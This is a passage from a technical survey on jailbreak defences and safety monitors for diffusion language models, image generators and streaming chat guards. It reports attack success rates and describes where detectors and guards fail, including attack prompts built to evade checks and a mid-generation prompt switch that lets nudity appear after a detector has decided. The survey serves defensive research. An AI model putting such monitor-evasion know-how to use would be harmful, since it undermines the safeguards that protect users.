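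Correct answers can disappear in the same way. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) checked LLaDA's complete prediction at each of 64 steps on GSM8K mathematics problems. The prediction contained the right answer at some step for 80.5 percent of problems, but the final text was right for only 68.5 percent. In one case the model predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55 and finished with 2. A vote across all the steps, with more weight on later ones, raised accuracy by an average of only 1.5 points over several benchmarks, because temporary correct answers look much like temporary wrong ones.

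#### How early the answer is available

*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines when LLaDA's top predictions first matched the correct answer, using only GSM8K problems that the model eventually got right.

| Setting | Matched by progress 0.25 | Matched by progress 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident predictions written first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
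| The same, with "Answer:" added near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Predictions written in random order | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The random-order setting in the last row also used a different block size. LLaDA treated all 256 positions as one block there, but worked through blocks of 32 in the confidence-based setting. The answer usually comes near the end of the text, so the block size could explain much of the gap.

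These figures also give the first match, not a commitment point, because the prediction may change afterwards and change back. The study excludes problems where the model found the right answer and then lost it. The table does show that the same network can have an answer available much earlier or later depending on the decoding settings.

Li, Zhou and colleagues use early answers to save computation. Their method, Prophet, fills all the remaining positions at once when the top prediction is far enough ahead of the second, which reduced the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4. *Just on Time* (2026) applies a similar rule to each token separately. Such shortcuts leave fewer steps in which safety measures can intervene.

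### Writing a refusal before it fades

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, which needs no retraining. During the first eight steps, the software examines the first eight positions. It writes the most likely refusal word at a masked position if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

- The combined probability of refusal words is at or above the threshold used for an active signal.
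- It exceeds the combined probability of compliant words, such as "sure" and "here", by at least 0.001.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens.

The software can add at most two words per response this way. The attack success rates changed as follows, where the last row shows results for an attack designed for diffusion language models.

| Test | LLaDA, before → after | Dream, before → after |
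|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% → 1.60% | 1.92% → 0.00% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00% → 0.00% | 2.00% → 0.00% |
| HarmBench | 28.75% → 23.25% | 10.00% → 5.25% |
| HarmBench with attack | 40.50% → 34.00% | 26.50% → 12.75% |

The increase for LLaDA on StrongREJECT is one extra unsafe answer. HarmBench is more informative because the models give more unsafe answers on it without the method. On HarmBench, the method removed about a fifth of LLaDA's unsafe answers and about half of Dream's. Most of LLaDA's failures therefore either lack an early refusal signal that meets the conditions or stay unsafe after the software writes a refusal word.

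Two people also judged LLaDA's responses to 100 JailbreakBench prompts with the same attack. One counted a drop from 14 unsafe answers to 7, and the other a drop from 12 to 8, so the improvement does not depend on the automatic judge. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a point. Neither task includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so an increase in false refusals would not show up in these results.

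Wang and colleagues also varied how long the method stays active. On the same 100 prompts, the attack success rate was 5 percent when the method ran for two or four steps, 6 percent for eight, and 8 percent for 16 or 64, the same as without the method. This seems to favour early intervention, but the differences are only one to three prompts. A longer run still includes the early opportunities to write a refusal, so it should keep their benefit unless later additions do harm.

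### Training refusals into later steps

Training can extend safety beyond the earliest steps. In A2D, Jeung and colleagues mask a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and train the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position. For safe answers, they train it to restore the original tokens. The masks can fall anywhere in the text, and the masked share varies from almost none to all, so the training covers every stage of denoising.

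Across five kinds of attack, this training lowered the average success rate from 60.2 to 6.8 percent for LLaDA and from 40.2 to 2.8 percent for Dream. It also protected LLaDA when the writing order changed. Across five orders, including right to left and random, one automated attack succeeded 71 to 77 percent of the time before training and 9 to 23 percent afterward.

The trained models answered all the harmless prompts in XSTest, but results on longer prompts were mixed. On the 70 longest harmless prompts from OR-Bench, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7 to 47.1 percent, while the compliance of a related model, LLaDA-1.5, rose from 45.7 to 54.3 percent.

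A2D also lets the software refuse at the first step if the model gives the end-of-text token a high enough probability at the first masked position. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 refused harmful prompts six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but increased false refusals. An early signal can therefore be a good basis for action if training has tied it to the outcome.

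In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma train a model to recover by producing safe responses from half-finished texts that already contain words complying with a harmful request. They report that this also improves resistance to conventional attacks, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

#### Refusals in the middle of the text

Xie and colleagues argue that the middle of a response matters more than the beginning. Their method, MOSA, uses reinforcement learning to place a refusal, followed by an end-of-text token, between the 20th and 60th tokens. Across eight attacks, two benchmarks and two judges, success rates against LLaDA were 57 to 80 percent before training, 22 to 36 percent after the same training aimed at the opening, and 2 to 15 percent after MOSA. Scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed little, but those tests do not measure false refusals.

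The claim about the middle seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found the largest effects at the beginning. Xie and colleagues based it on a test in which phrases inserted at later positions led to more harmful answers. But they used one set of phrases at the beginning and another in the middle, while Wang and colleagues used the same phrase throughout, so the wording may explain the difference. In both studies the phrase was present from the start of denoising, so even a phrase in the middle of the text was early in the process.

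MOSA could succeed even if the middle of a response were no more important than the rest. Attacks often target the opening, so a refusal later in the response gives the model a second chance, and the end-of-text token limits how much harmful text can follow. Xie and colleagues observed that the model sometimes began to comply, then wrote the refusal further along in the text a few steps later, and the rest of the response became incoherent.

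### Reopening written tokens

The early steps have so much influence partly because standard masked diffusion can't change a token once it is written. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) calls such a token "locked-in". One early token can then determine everything that follows, as in the theoretical example of two masked strings.

Remasking removes this restriction by turning a written token back into a mask, so that the model can predict it again. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way, but many papers also use it for leaving low-confidence predictions masked. In *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025), the model remasks its own earlier tokens and predicts them again using the text written since.

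Reopening a token does not guarantee different content. If the software had a 5 percent chance of reopening each written token at every step, only about 4 percent of tokens would never be reopened in 64 steps. But the model would predict each replacement from the surrounding text, so if that text were harmful, the replacement probably would be too. Safety methods therefore reopen many tokens together and steer the new predictions away from harmful content.

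DiffuGuard does this after the first block. If the model's activations suggest an attack, the software reopens a random part of the block and forbids the tokens that were there before. This repair lowered the success rates of two attacks designed for diffusion language models, tested on LLaDA, from 90 to 60 percent and from 98 to 52 percent. The check compares the activations with those for the harmful request alone, so the software must first separate that request from the attack text around it, which may be difficult.

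DiffuGuard also adds randomness to the choice of which tokens to write, mostly in the early steps. According to the abstract, the complete system, which includes a safety reminder in the prompt, lowered the average attack success rate across four models from 47.9 to 14.7 percent. Without the reminder, the rate was 27.8 percent.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, measured whether harmful content persists when nobody intervenes. They gave each token LLaDA had written a harmfulness score based on its activations. The score can change as the surrounding text fills in, even though the token stays the same. In successful attacks, 80 percent of the tokens that scored as risky when written still did so 32 steps later, and 72 percent did after 96 steps, so later denoising usually does not neutralise harmful content.

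The method checks the response once, after the first of four blocks (progress 0.25). If a small classifier flags the response, the method reopens the whole block, masks 80 percent of the prompt and steers the new predictions towards safety. On StrongREJECT, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 47.5 to 25.6 percent for LLaDA, but only from 21.0 to 18.5 percent for Dream. Masking most of the prompt weakens an attack, but it also removes much of the request, so the new response can be safe merely because it is irrelevant.

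In the same tests, DiffuGuard raised Dream's rate from 21.0 to 38.0 percent, although its developers had found large improvements on that model against other attacks. The benefit of reopening tokens thus depends heavily on the attack and the setup.

All these timing experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that do not normally revise what they have written, and Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to more complex designs. More recently, *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that edits tokens it has already written, and *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes turning such tokens back into masks instead. With either method, a harmful token could appear early without settling whether the final response is harmful. Forcing the same refusal word into every response at successive steps, as Li, Nie and colleagues did with LLaDA, would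 show whether the early steps still have the most influence in these models.

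## Detecting and redirecting unsafe images before they are finished

An image service can look for unsafe content in the prompt, in the half-finished image or in the finished one. Checking the prompt takes little compute, but the prompt often does not determine whether the image will be unsafe. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) generated ten images for each prompt in I2P, a collection of prompts from real users. 32 percent of the images were unsafe, but 83 percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. If the prompt alone decided the outcome, the two figures would be equal. Some of the variation comes from the judge that labelled the images, though. Of two published pictures of hands from the same prompt, it labelled one as sexual and the other as safe.

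Unsafe content can be detected in the finished image, based on what is actually there, but this saves no computation. Detectors that run partway through generation are meant to assess the image itself while the remaining steps can still be skipped.

### What a detector can read partway

Most large image models denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder network turns it into pixels at the end. A partway detector has to use the noisy latent or something the network computes from it. Five recent detectors use different signals:

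- IGD, short for in-generation detection, classifies the noise that the network predicts.
- Wukong, the detector built by Liu and colleagues, reads features from inside the network.
- FlowGuard, which Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) present in *FLOWGUARD*, turns the noisy latent into a small, rough picture and classifies that.
- InGuard, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, classifies the running estimate without decoding it.
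- CSTI, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compares the network's activations with and without the prompt.

Wukong uses cross-attention, the part of the network that links words in the prompt to regions of the image. It feeds this part seven words for unsafe categories, such as "sexual" and "violence", using the image model's own weights. A small trained classifier then scores features from the regions that respond to each word.

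CSTI uses classifier-free guidance, which already runs the network twice at each step. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it subtracts the unprompted activations from the prompted ones. It summarises each channel of the difference by its mean and root mean square, and a linear classifier scores these values. The method needs almost no extra computation, but it cannot work on models that run only the prompted pass, as some fast models do.

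### One detector step by step

FlowGuard works as follows:

1. The image model carries out a denoising step and produces a new latent, z.
2. At selected steps, the software computes a rough picture, Wz + b, 128 pixels on each side.
3. A low-pass filter removes fine patterns from the picture and keeps the broad shapes.
4. An image classifier estimates the probability that the final image will be unsafe.
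5. If the probability is at least 0.5, the software stops and returns no image. Otherwise denoising continues, and the full decoder runs after the last step.

W and b come from fitting the formula to the real decoder's output. Yang and colleagues found that 100 pairs of latents and images were enough to produce recognisable pictures. Their smallest version has only 12 parameters and computes each of three colours as a weighted sum of four latent channels. The colours are slightly wrong and the details are blurred, but the classifier mainly needs to recognise the scene.

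The filter helps because noise varies randomly from one pixel to the next, so it mostly cancels out over a wide area, while large shapes remain. The filter also removes small details, whether or not they are dangerous. InGuard needs such a filter less because the network has already subtracted its predicted noise from the running estimate.

Yang and colleagues trained the classifier first on late steps and then on earlier, noisier ones. Its F1 score rose from 0.75 at the earliest step tested to 0.95 near the end of denoising. A version without this gradual training peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, apparently because it had learned the noise patterns of a few particular steps.

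FlowGuard was adapted to new image models by refitting only the parameters W and b on unlabelled images. At step 20 of 50, its F1 score was 0.86 to 0.90 on the five models used in training and 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. On two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe images. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it also flagged roughly 8 to 28 percent of safe images, depending on the model.

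F1 makes weak detectors look better than they are in this test. Falconsai, an ordinary image filter, marked every half-finished picture as unsafe and still got F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.73.

The reported savings in decoding time also look too large. Yang and colleagues say their formula cut the time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds, but Liu and colleagues decoded an SDXL image with the full decoder in only 0.46 seconds.

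### Accuracy, false alarms and timing

The table gives the results that each team reported for its own detector. "Steps skipped" applies only to images that the detector stops.

| Detector | Decides at | Steps skipped | Detection | Safe cases flagged | Models outside training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | step 10 of 50 | 80% | AUROC 0.88 to 0.95 | not fixed | results on three related models |
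| CSTI | step 15 of 50 | 70% | catches 92 to 96% | set to 5% | none, fitted to each model |
| FlowGuard | step 20 of 50 | 60% | F1 0.74 to 0.90 | about 8 to 28% | four, with a refitted decoder |
| InGuard | step 4 of 9, 5 of 10 or 9 of 20 | 50 to 56% | F1 0.3 to 1.7 points below a finished-image check | 9.4% on one model | none, fitted to each model |

All four teams tested on prompts that were not in the training data, but only the Wukong and CSTI teams also tested on attack prompts written to evade safety checks. Wukong's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.92 on three kinds of attack prompt, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the best text filter in the same test.

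Accuracy improves with progress, but much of the signal is there very early:

| Detector and measure | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Wukong, AUROC | above 0.70 at step 1 | 0.88 to 0.95 at step 10 |
| CSTI, unsafe requests caught | 85 to 88% at step 5 | 92% at step 15 |
| FlowGuard, F1 | 0.75 at the earliest step tested | 0.95 at step 49 |

Combining steps 5, 10 and 15 raised CSTI's detection rate from 92 to 94.5 percent. The combined version also flagged only 4.2 percent of safe requests, while versions that used a single step flagged 10.4 to 15.9 percent. CSTI sets its threshold with 200 safe prompts and stops a request only if at most 14 of them scored as high. This should keep false alarms at or below 7.5 percent on average, as long as new safe requests resemble those 200. The single-step versions exceeded that limit, so the safe test prompts probably differed from the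 200 used to set the threshold, which would also happen in a real service.

Li, Wu and colleagues also ran several rival methods themselves on five image models. In the table, "hard safe prompts" are harmless requests that closely resemble unsafe ones. Detect-and-Guide normally steers the image as well, but they tested only its detector.

| Method | What it reads | Unsafe requests caught at 5% false alarms | Hard safe prompts flagged |
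|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | prompt | 25% | 38% |
| Latent Guard | prompt | 40 to 43% | 14 to 16% |
| GuardT2I | prompt | 40 to 42% | 26 to 33% |
| Detect-and-Guide | attention to unsafe concepts | 43 to 60% | 8% |
| Wukong | network features | 76 to 87% | 18 to 20% |
| IGD | predicted noise | 76 to 91% | 16% |
| CSTI | guidance difference | 92 to 96% | 5 to 8% |

The trainable methods, including CSTI, adapted to 200 of the hard safe prompts before that test, while the others kept their released settings. More importantly, CSTI is meant to recognise unsafe requests, even when the resulting image would have been harmless. A detector could do this from the prompt's influence on the network, without any information about the particular image, so CSTI's strong result at step 5 does not show that the image was settled by then. Wukong's results are better evidence about the image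 because Liu and colleagues labelled each image individually.

#### Prompt, partway and finished-image checks

*InGuard* allows the most direct comparison of the three places to check. These are its results for Z-Image-Turbo, a model that needs only nine steps:

| Check | Unsafe images caught | Safe images flagged | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 98.8% | 39.3% | 0 |
| Running estimate | 95.6% | 9.4% | 4 |
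| Finished image | 95.5% | 8.8% | 9 |

The partway check did almost as well as the finished-image check while using fewer than half the steps. The three false-alarm rates may not have been calculated from exactly the same safe images, but the gap between the prompt check and the other two is too large to be explained by that difference. Many of the prompt check's false alarms were requests for unsafe content that happened to produce a safe image. A service that wants to refuse such requests would not count them as errors.

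The prompt check also caught far more here than the text filters did in the CSTI study. The *InGuard* prompts describe real images without disguising the requested content. So prompt checks can look excellent or poor depending on how many users are trying to evade them.

*Wukong Framework* claims in its abstract that Wukong is about as accurate as image filters, but Liu and colleagues made no direct comparison.

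#### How much computing a partway check saves

Liu and colleagues' timings imply that generating a complete SDXL image takes 7.9 seconds and that Wukong stops an unsafe image after 1.9 seconds. Its classifier adds 0.12 seconds to every image it lets through. If the service also keeps its check on finished images, Wukong saves time overall only when it stops more than about 2 percent of requests.

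Stopping flagged images early saves computing time, but most of that saving can come from safe images stopped by mistake. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is unsafe, and a detector catches 95 percent of unsafe requests but wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it stops 95 unsafe images and 495 safe ones.

#### Differences between judges

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the judges follow different rules. For FlowGuard's training labels, Yang and colleagues told a vision-language model to call an image unsafe if there was any reasonable doubt. The labelling rules in *InGuard* treat ambiguous or blurred content as safe but count any visible blood as gore. A dark, blurred picture of a possible wound could therefore be labelled unsafe under FlowGuard's rule and safe under InGuard's. FlowGuard's test labels came from people, who may have used a different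 standard from both.

### Steering the image instead of stopping it

Stopping an image leaves the user with nothing, so other methods try to redirect it. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues published in 2023, runs the network a third time with a description of unsafe content as the prompt, then steers the image away from the result. The safety guidance is off during an initial warm-up period so that the picture's composition can form as usual. A longer warm-up preserves more of the original picture but leaves fewer steps for the correction. The strongest preset, Max, has no warm-up.

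A negative prompt works in a similar way. The user lists unwanted content, and the network processes that list in the run that would normally have no prompt. Classifier-free guidance then steers the image away from that content. Ban, Wang and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) that negative prompts take effect only after the ordinary prompt has started to produce the unwanted content.

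Detect-and-Guide detects harmful concepts in the network's attention maps, then adjusts its guidance to match. This avoids steering harmless images, but it cannot correct content it fails to detect. In the comparison above, its detector caught only about half of the unsafe requests.

InGuard also changes the prompt before denoising begins. It identifies the risky words and removes the unsafe part of their numerical representation, and the model uses the altered prompt at every step. Depending on the model, this made 30 to 68 percent of unsafe images safe and noticeably changed 1 to 8 percent of harmless ones. The partway detector then checks whatever remains. With a prompt filter added, 97.9 to 98.8 percent of requests ended safely, counting refusals as safe, compared with 44 to 57 percent without protection.

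#### Learning when to intervene

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to decide how strongly to steer an image as it is generated. In 50-step models, it does this every five steps, from 10% to 90% of the way through generation. Each time, a probe scores how unsafe the running estimate of the image looks, and the network sets the steering strength between 0 and 1.

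The correction uses two changes in the predicted noise, one caused by the user's prompt and the other by an unsafe prompt. For each number in the latent, the method takes the smaller change, but only if both have the same sign and the unsafe change is at least 0.05. It then multiplies the result by 3a and subtracts the product from the noise prediction.

Suppose the user's prompt changes one number by 0.20 and the unsafe prompt changes it by 0.12. Guidance at the usual strength of 7.5 amplifies the user's prompt's change to 1.50. With a = 0.5, the method subtracts 3 × 0.5 × 0.12, or 0.18, leaving 1.32. If the two changes had opposite signs, the method would subtract nothing. Even at full strength, the method can cancel at most 40 percent of the user's prompt's influence on any number, which may be one reason some images stay unsafe.

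During training, the network earns a reward whenever the unsafe score falls between checks. The weight on this reward rises from 0.1 to 1.0 during denoising, because early estimates are less like the final image. The network loses reward for strong interventions and for moving the image far from its original course. At the end, it receives another reward if the image is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt.

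Han and Lee compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fréchet inception distance measures the loss in image quality, and lower values are better. SAFREE is another method that edits the prompt's representation.

| Method | Unsafe, ordinary prompts | Unsafe, attack prompts | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 41% | 49% | 14.43 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 23% | 20% | 18.79 |
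| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 17.12 |
| Han and Lee's method | 21% | 17% | 15.76 |

The new method was no safer than SAFREE on ordinary prompts, so its main advantages are image quality and a small safety gain on attack prompts. About a fifth of the images were still unsafe. The results were similar with a judge not used in training.

When Han and Lee removed the rewards given partway through generation and trained the network on the final reward alone, 31 percent of images from ordinary prompts were unsafe, compared with 19 percent for the full method in the same test. Removing the final reward instead had little effect on safety but raised the Fréchet inception distance to 18.43.

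More frequent checks also reduced the share of unsafe images, but they slowed generation. With a check at every step, 17 percent of images were unsafe and each image took 4.35 seconds. With a check every five steps, 21 percent were unsafe and each image took 2.05 seconds. With a check every six steps, the unsafe share jumped to 34 percent. Han and Lee conclude that unsafe content builds up between checks, but going from every five steps to every six only reduces the number of checks from nine to eight. The jump may instead mean that the trained network is sensitive to the exact schedule of checks.

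### Whether guidance can start too early

These results seem to conflict. Guidance should begin before anyone can recognise an unsafe object, because the scene settles early, but a negative prompt has little effect until that object starts to form.

The earlier example of a knife that is equally likely to appear in any of ten places shows how both can be true. Early on, subtracting the average of the possible pictures removes a tenth of a knife from each place, though nine of those places will never contain one. The overall size of this correction is √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.32. Once the place is settled, the same subtraction removes a full knife from that place alone, a correction of size 1. The later correction is therefore about three times as strong, and it changes only the place where the knife would appear.

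The picture is also easier to change early on, so a weak correction can still help if the sampler repeats it at many steps. In the two-cloud calculation from the theory, a push of constant strength worked best near the middle of the critical window. Subtraction probably works best over a similar period, after the unwanted object has begun to take shape but before the surrounding image makes it hard to remove.

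This limitation applies to methods that subtract unwanted content, such as Han and Lee's, whose correction is zero at any strength when the user's prompt is not pushing towards unsafe content. Replacing the prompt or editing its representation can work from the first step because it gives the network something else to draw.

Even a complete change of prompt can leave traces of the original if it comes too late. Liu and colleagues began one image with a prompt about a girl covered in blood and switched to a dog on grass after the first denoising step, but blood still appeared in the result. This is a single picture, and in the cartoon experiments described earlier, a switch at progress 0.28 could replace a character. However, the new character had a similar outline, so the switch did not have to undo the layout.

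### Unsafe content that appears late

A detector that checks only once can miss content that forms afterwards. Han and Lee tested this by starting with a safe prompt and switching partway through to an unsafe version of the same scene. At the switch, they also added a small disturbance to the latent to make the final image more unsafe.

| Progress at the switch | Unsafe without protection | Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | Han and Lee's method |
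|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, unsafe prompt throughout | 44% | 22% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 60 or 68% | 51% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 61% | 48% |

Han and Lee's method prevented more than half of the unsafe images when the switch came at progress 0.3 or 0.5, but only about a quarter when it came at 0.7, with only three of its nine checks left. The paper gives two different figures for the unprotected model at 0.3. All these prompts involved nudity, and the experiment shows that nudity can still enter a picture at progress 0.7, well after the detectors described above have made their decisions.

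This attack requires control over the model while it is running. Users of an online service normally lack that control, and someone running an open model could remove the safety system instead. The experiment is therefore more useful as a test of late changes than as a model of a common attack.

Small details could cause the same problem without an attack. By the earlier rough calculation, a detail that covers 1 percent of the picture might not settle until about progress 0.53, but all four detectors with a reported decision point decide by 0.50. FlowGuard's low resolution and filter make such details even harder to find. The main results cover categories such as nudity and violence, not the size of the unsafe region, so a high average score could hide poor detection of a small weapon or symbol. A service that needs to catch these would still have to check the finished image.

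Models with few steps give these methods fewer chances to act. *InGuard* shows that a check can work in a nine-step model, but a four-step model can be stopped early at only three points, and half the computation is done by the second. A method that steers every five steps would never act in such a model. Nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because outside researchers cannot read the internal states of closed ones. Companies that run closed models could build similar detectors, but they would have to train and test them on their own systems.

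## Monitoring text while it is written, and the choice between acting early and acting late

An image service can hide a picture until it is finished, but most chat services show text as the model writes it. If a service checks only the finished response, users will already have seen any unwanted text, unless the service makes them all wait for the check. Streaming guards are classifiers meant to avoid both problems by checking a response as it is written and stopping it partway if necessary.

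### How a streaming guard decides

A guard scores the risk of the text so far after every token, every few tokens or every sentence, and stops the response when the score passes a threshold. Some guards are separate language models that read only the text. Others are probes on the protected model's activations, like the probes used on partial reasoning.

Frequent checks create many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1 harmless token in 10,000, independently each time. A harmless response of 500 tokens then has a 4.9 percent chance of at least one false flag. If the guard has to flag two tokens before it stops the response, the chance of wrongly stopping it is 0.12 percent. Real false flags cluster around the same alarming words, so waiting for a second flag helps less than this calculation suggests. Waiting also lets more harmful text through.

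Training is also harder than for an ordinary classifier. Labeling individual tokens takes a lot of work, and people disagree about the labels. A label for the whole response is easier to produce but does not show where the harm begins. If developers copy that label to every token, they train the guard to flag harmless words in unsafe answers, such as an opening "The".

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) get token scores from whole-response labels by assuming that harm starts late and then persists. They train their guard, also called Kelp, to score the first ten tokens as safe and the last ten according to the response's label. In between, they penalise frequent changes and falls in risk. On the WildGuard data, a version without these rules had an F1 of 0.84 when only its score at the last token counted, but 0.51 when any flagged token stopped the response. With the rules, these scores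 were 0.85 and 0.83. Kelp reads activations and adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token.

A service can also delay the display slightly. In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the guard checks one sentence while the model writes the next into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The researchers simulated responses of 16 chunks, each about 10 tokens long, with checks that took 36 milliseconds. At speeds up to 160 tokens per second, each check finished before the next chunk was ready, so the whole response arrived only 36 milliseconds late. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. However, the first words would take longer to appear, about 290 milliseconds instead of 25 at 40 tokens per second.

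### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained their Streaming Content Monitor on labels for individual tokens. They produced the labels mostly by machine:

1. A language model labelled each sentence of each response as harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers kept the responses whose overall label agreed with the sentence labels, which left about 29,000.
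3. In each harmful sentence, software marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless.

These labels are crude, because an innocent noun in a harmful sentence counts as harmful.

The monitor is a modified Qwen2.5 model with two outputs during training. One scores each token, and the other scores the complete response at its last token. An extra penalty makes them consistent:

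L = −log(1 − c_response + c_response × c_token)

Here c_response is the score for the whole response and c_token is the highest score of any single token. If the monitor scores the response at 0.9 but no token above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty thus pushes the monitor to label at least one token as harmful in every response it labels as harmful. Without the penalty, the largest version caught 92.4 percent of harmful responses instead of 97.2 percent.

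In use, only the token scorer runs, and the software stops the response after k harmful tokens. Raising k increased precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) from about 0.84 to 0.98, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer support.

The largest version wrongly stopped 2.3 percent of harmless responses. The same base model, trained only on complete responses, wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of them when it read each response in full and 36.8 percent when it checked after every token. An ordinary text classifier can therefore perform badly as a streaming guard, even if the developer tunes k.

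### StreamGuard, a guard that forecasts

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a monitor that estimates how a response will end instead of looking for harmful tokens. It learns to predict the average harmfulness of the possible continuations of the text so far. If the judge scores every finished response as 0 or 1, this average is the outcome probability, so StreamGuard learns to predict the result of a restart experiment without running one.

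The researchers built the training targets from real restarts:

1. They cut a response at many points, densely near the beginning and more sparsely later in long responses.
2. At each cut, four language models wrote four continuations each.
3. A safety classifier scored the 16 results, and their average became the target for that cut.
4. At the end of the response, the target was the known label.

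With 16 restarts, a target's standard error can reach 0.125, but the guard learns from many cuts, so much of this noise averages out. A harmless opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the response turns out unsafe, while an opening that nearly always leads to harm gets a high target before any harmful words appear.

The forecasts can be wrong because the four models are not the model that StreamGuard protects. If the protected model has learned to retract harmful text, it may recover from an opening that the four models would continue. StreamGuard would then overestimate the risk.

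In theory, forecasting need not cause many false alarms. Suppose a perfect forecaster stops a response once the probability that it will end unsafe reaches c. At least a share c of the responses it stops would have ended unsafe, so it stops at most (1 − c)/c safe responses for each unsafe one. That is at most one safe response for every unsafe one at c = 0.5, and one for every nine at c = 0.9. It also stops every unsafe response, because the probability reaches 1 by the end of each one. If a guard does much worse than this, its predictions are poor, and the randomness of generation does not explain the difference.

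### When the guards fire

Guards usually stop unsafe responses near the beginning. The Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10 percent of their tokens, and on average it had read 18 percent of a response when it stopped. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) reports that its guard, which reads the protected model's activations, made 86.3 percent of its correct detections of unsafe responses within the first 10 percent of the response.

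Such percentages depend heavily on response length. The table shows how much text SentGuard had read when it stopped unsafe responses in five benchmarks, and how many tokens it saved on average. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Benchmark | Share of response read | Tokens saved | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 21 |
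| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 22 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 16 |

SentGuard stopped after about 20 tokens in every benchmark, which is roughly two sentences by its definition. The savings differ by a factor of seven across benchmarks, mainly because some contain longer responses.

A monitor can stop a response early without predicting harm if the harmful text comes early. In the Streaming Content Monitor's data, a harmful response has about 21 sentences, and 46 percent of them are harmful. If harmful sentences fell at random, the first one would appear around the second sentence, or 10 percent of the way through. A monitor that only reacted to harmful text could therefore stop 18 percent of the way through.

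Kavumba and colleagues measured the timing of guards against sentences marked as unsafe in 813 responses. A guard was on time if it fired before the marked sentence ended.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, was trained to find the point at which a response becomes unsafe. StreamGuard's advantage comes from missing fewer unsafe responses, although it was late slightly more often. The test provides little evidence about forecasting because the marked sentence was the first one in 91 percent of the responses. The test also counts a guard as on time no matter how early it fires.

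#### Foresight or keywords

A guard that fires before any unsafe text appears may have predicted the outcome correctly, or it may have reacted to an alarming word. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 responses, then recorded where three guards first fired. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor fired near the beginning much more often than people placed marks there. The researchers' own guard, NExT-Guard, followed the marks closely.

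The timing data from Fang and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the two earlier guards fire prematurely because they react to keywords. Humans marked the point where harm becomes visible, but an outcome can be predictable or even fixed before then. If a user asks for dangerous instructions and the response opens with "Sure, here are the steps", a guard can be right to fire before the first step. Timing also depends on the threshold, because raising any guard's threshold makes it fire later.

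The Streaming Content Monitor shows some signs of both. Verbs and nouns trigger most of its stops, as expected from its training labels. But in one response that first condemned poaching, it also flagged the word "However", which came just before the instructions.

Harmless responses that contain alarming words are a better test, since a guard that reacts to keywords should stop many of them. *PGuard* reports that, in tests on XSTest and OR-Bench, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged only 0.45 percent of such responses, the Streaming Content Monitor 6.2 percent and NExT-Guard 44.1 percent. These results fit the keyword explanation for the monitor but not for Qwen3Guard-Stream. NExT-Guard, which had the most human-like timing, did worst.

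The result may understate NExT-Guard's performance, because the Alibaba researchers had to choose its settings themselves and ran it on a general-purpose model, whereas Fang and colleagues mainly used one already trained to detect unsafe content. A researcher could separate the two explanations directly by restarting each response from the point where the guard raised its alarm. If nearly all the continuations were unsafe, the early alarm was a good forecast.

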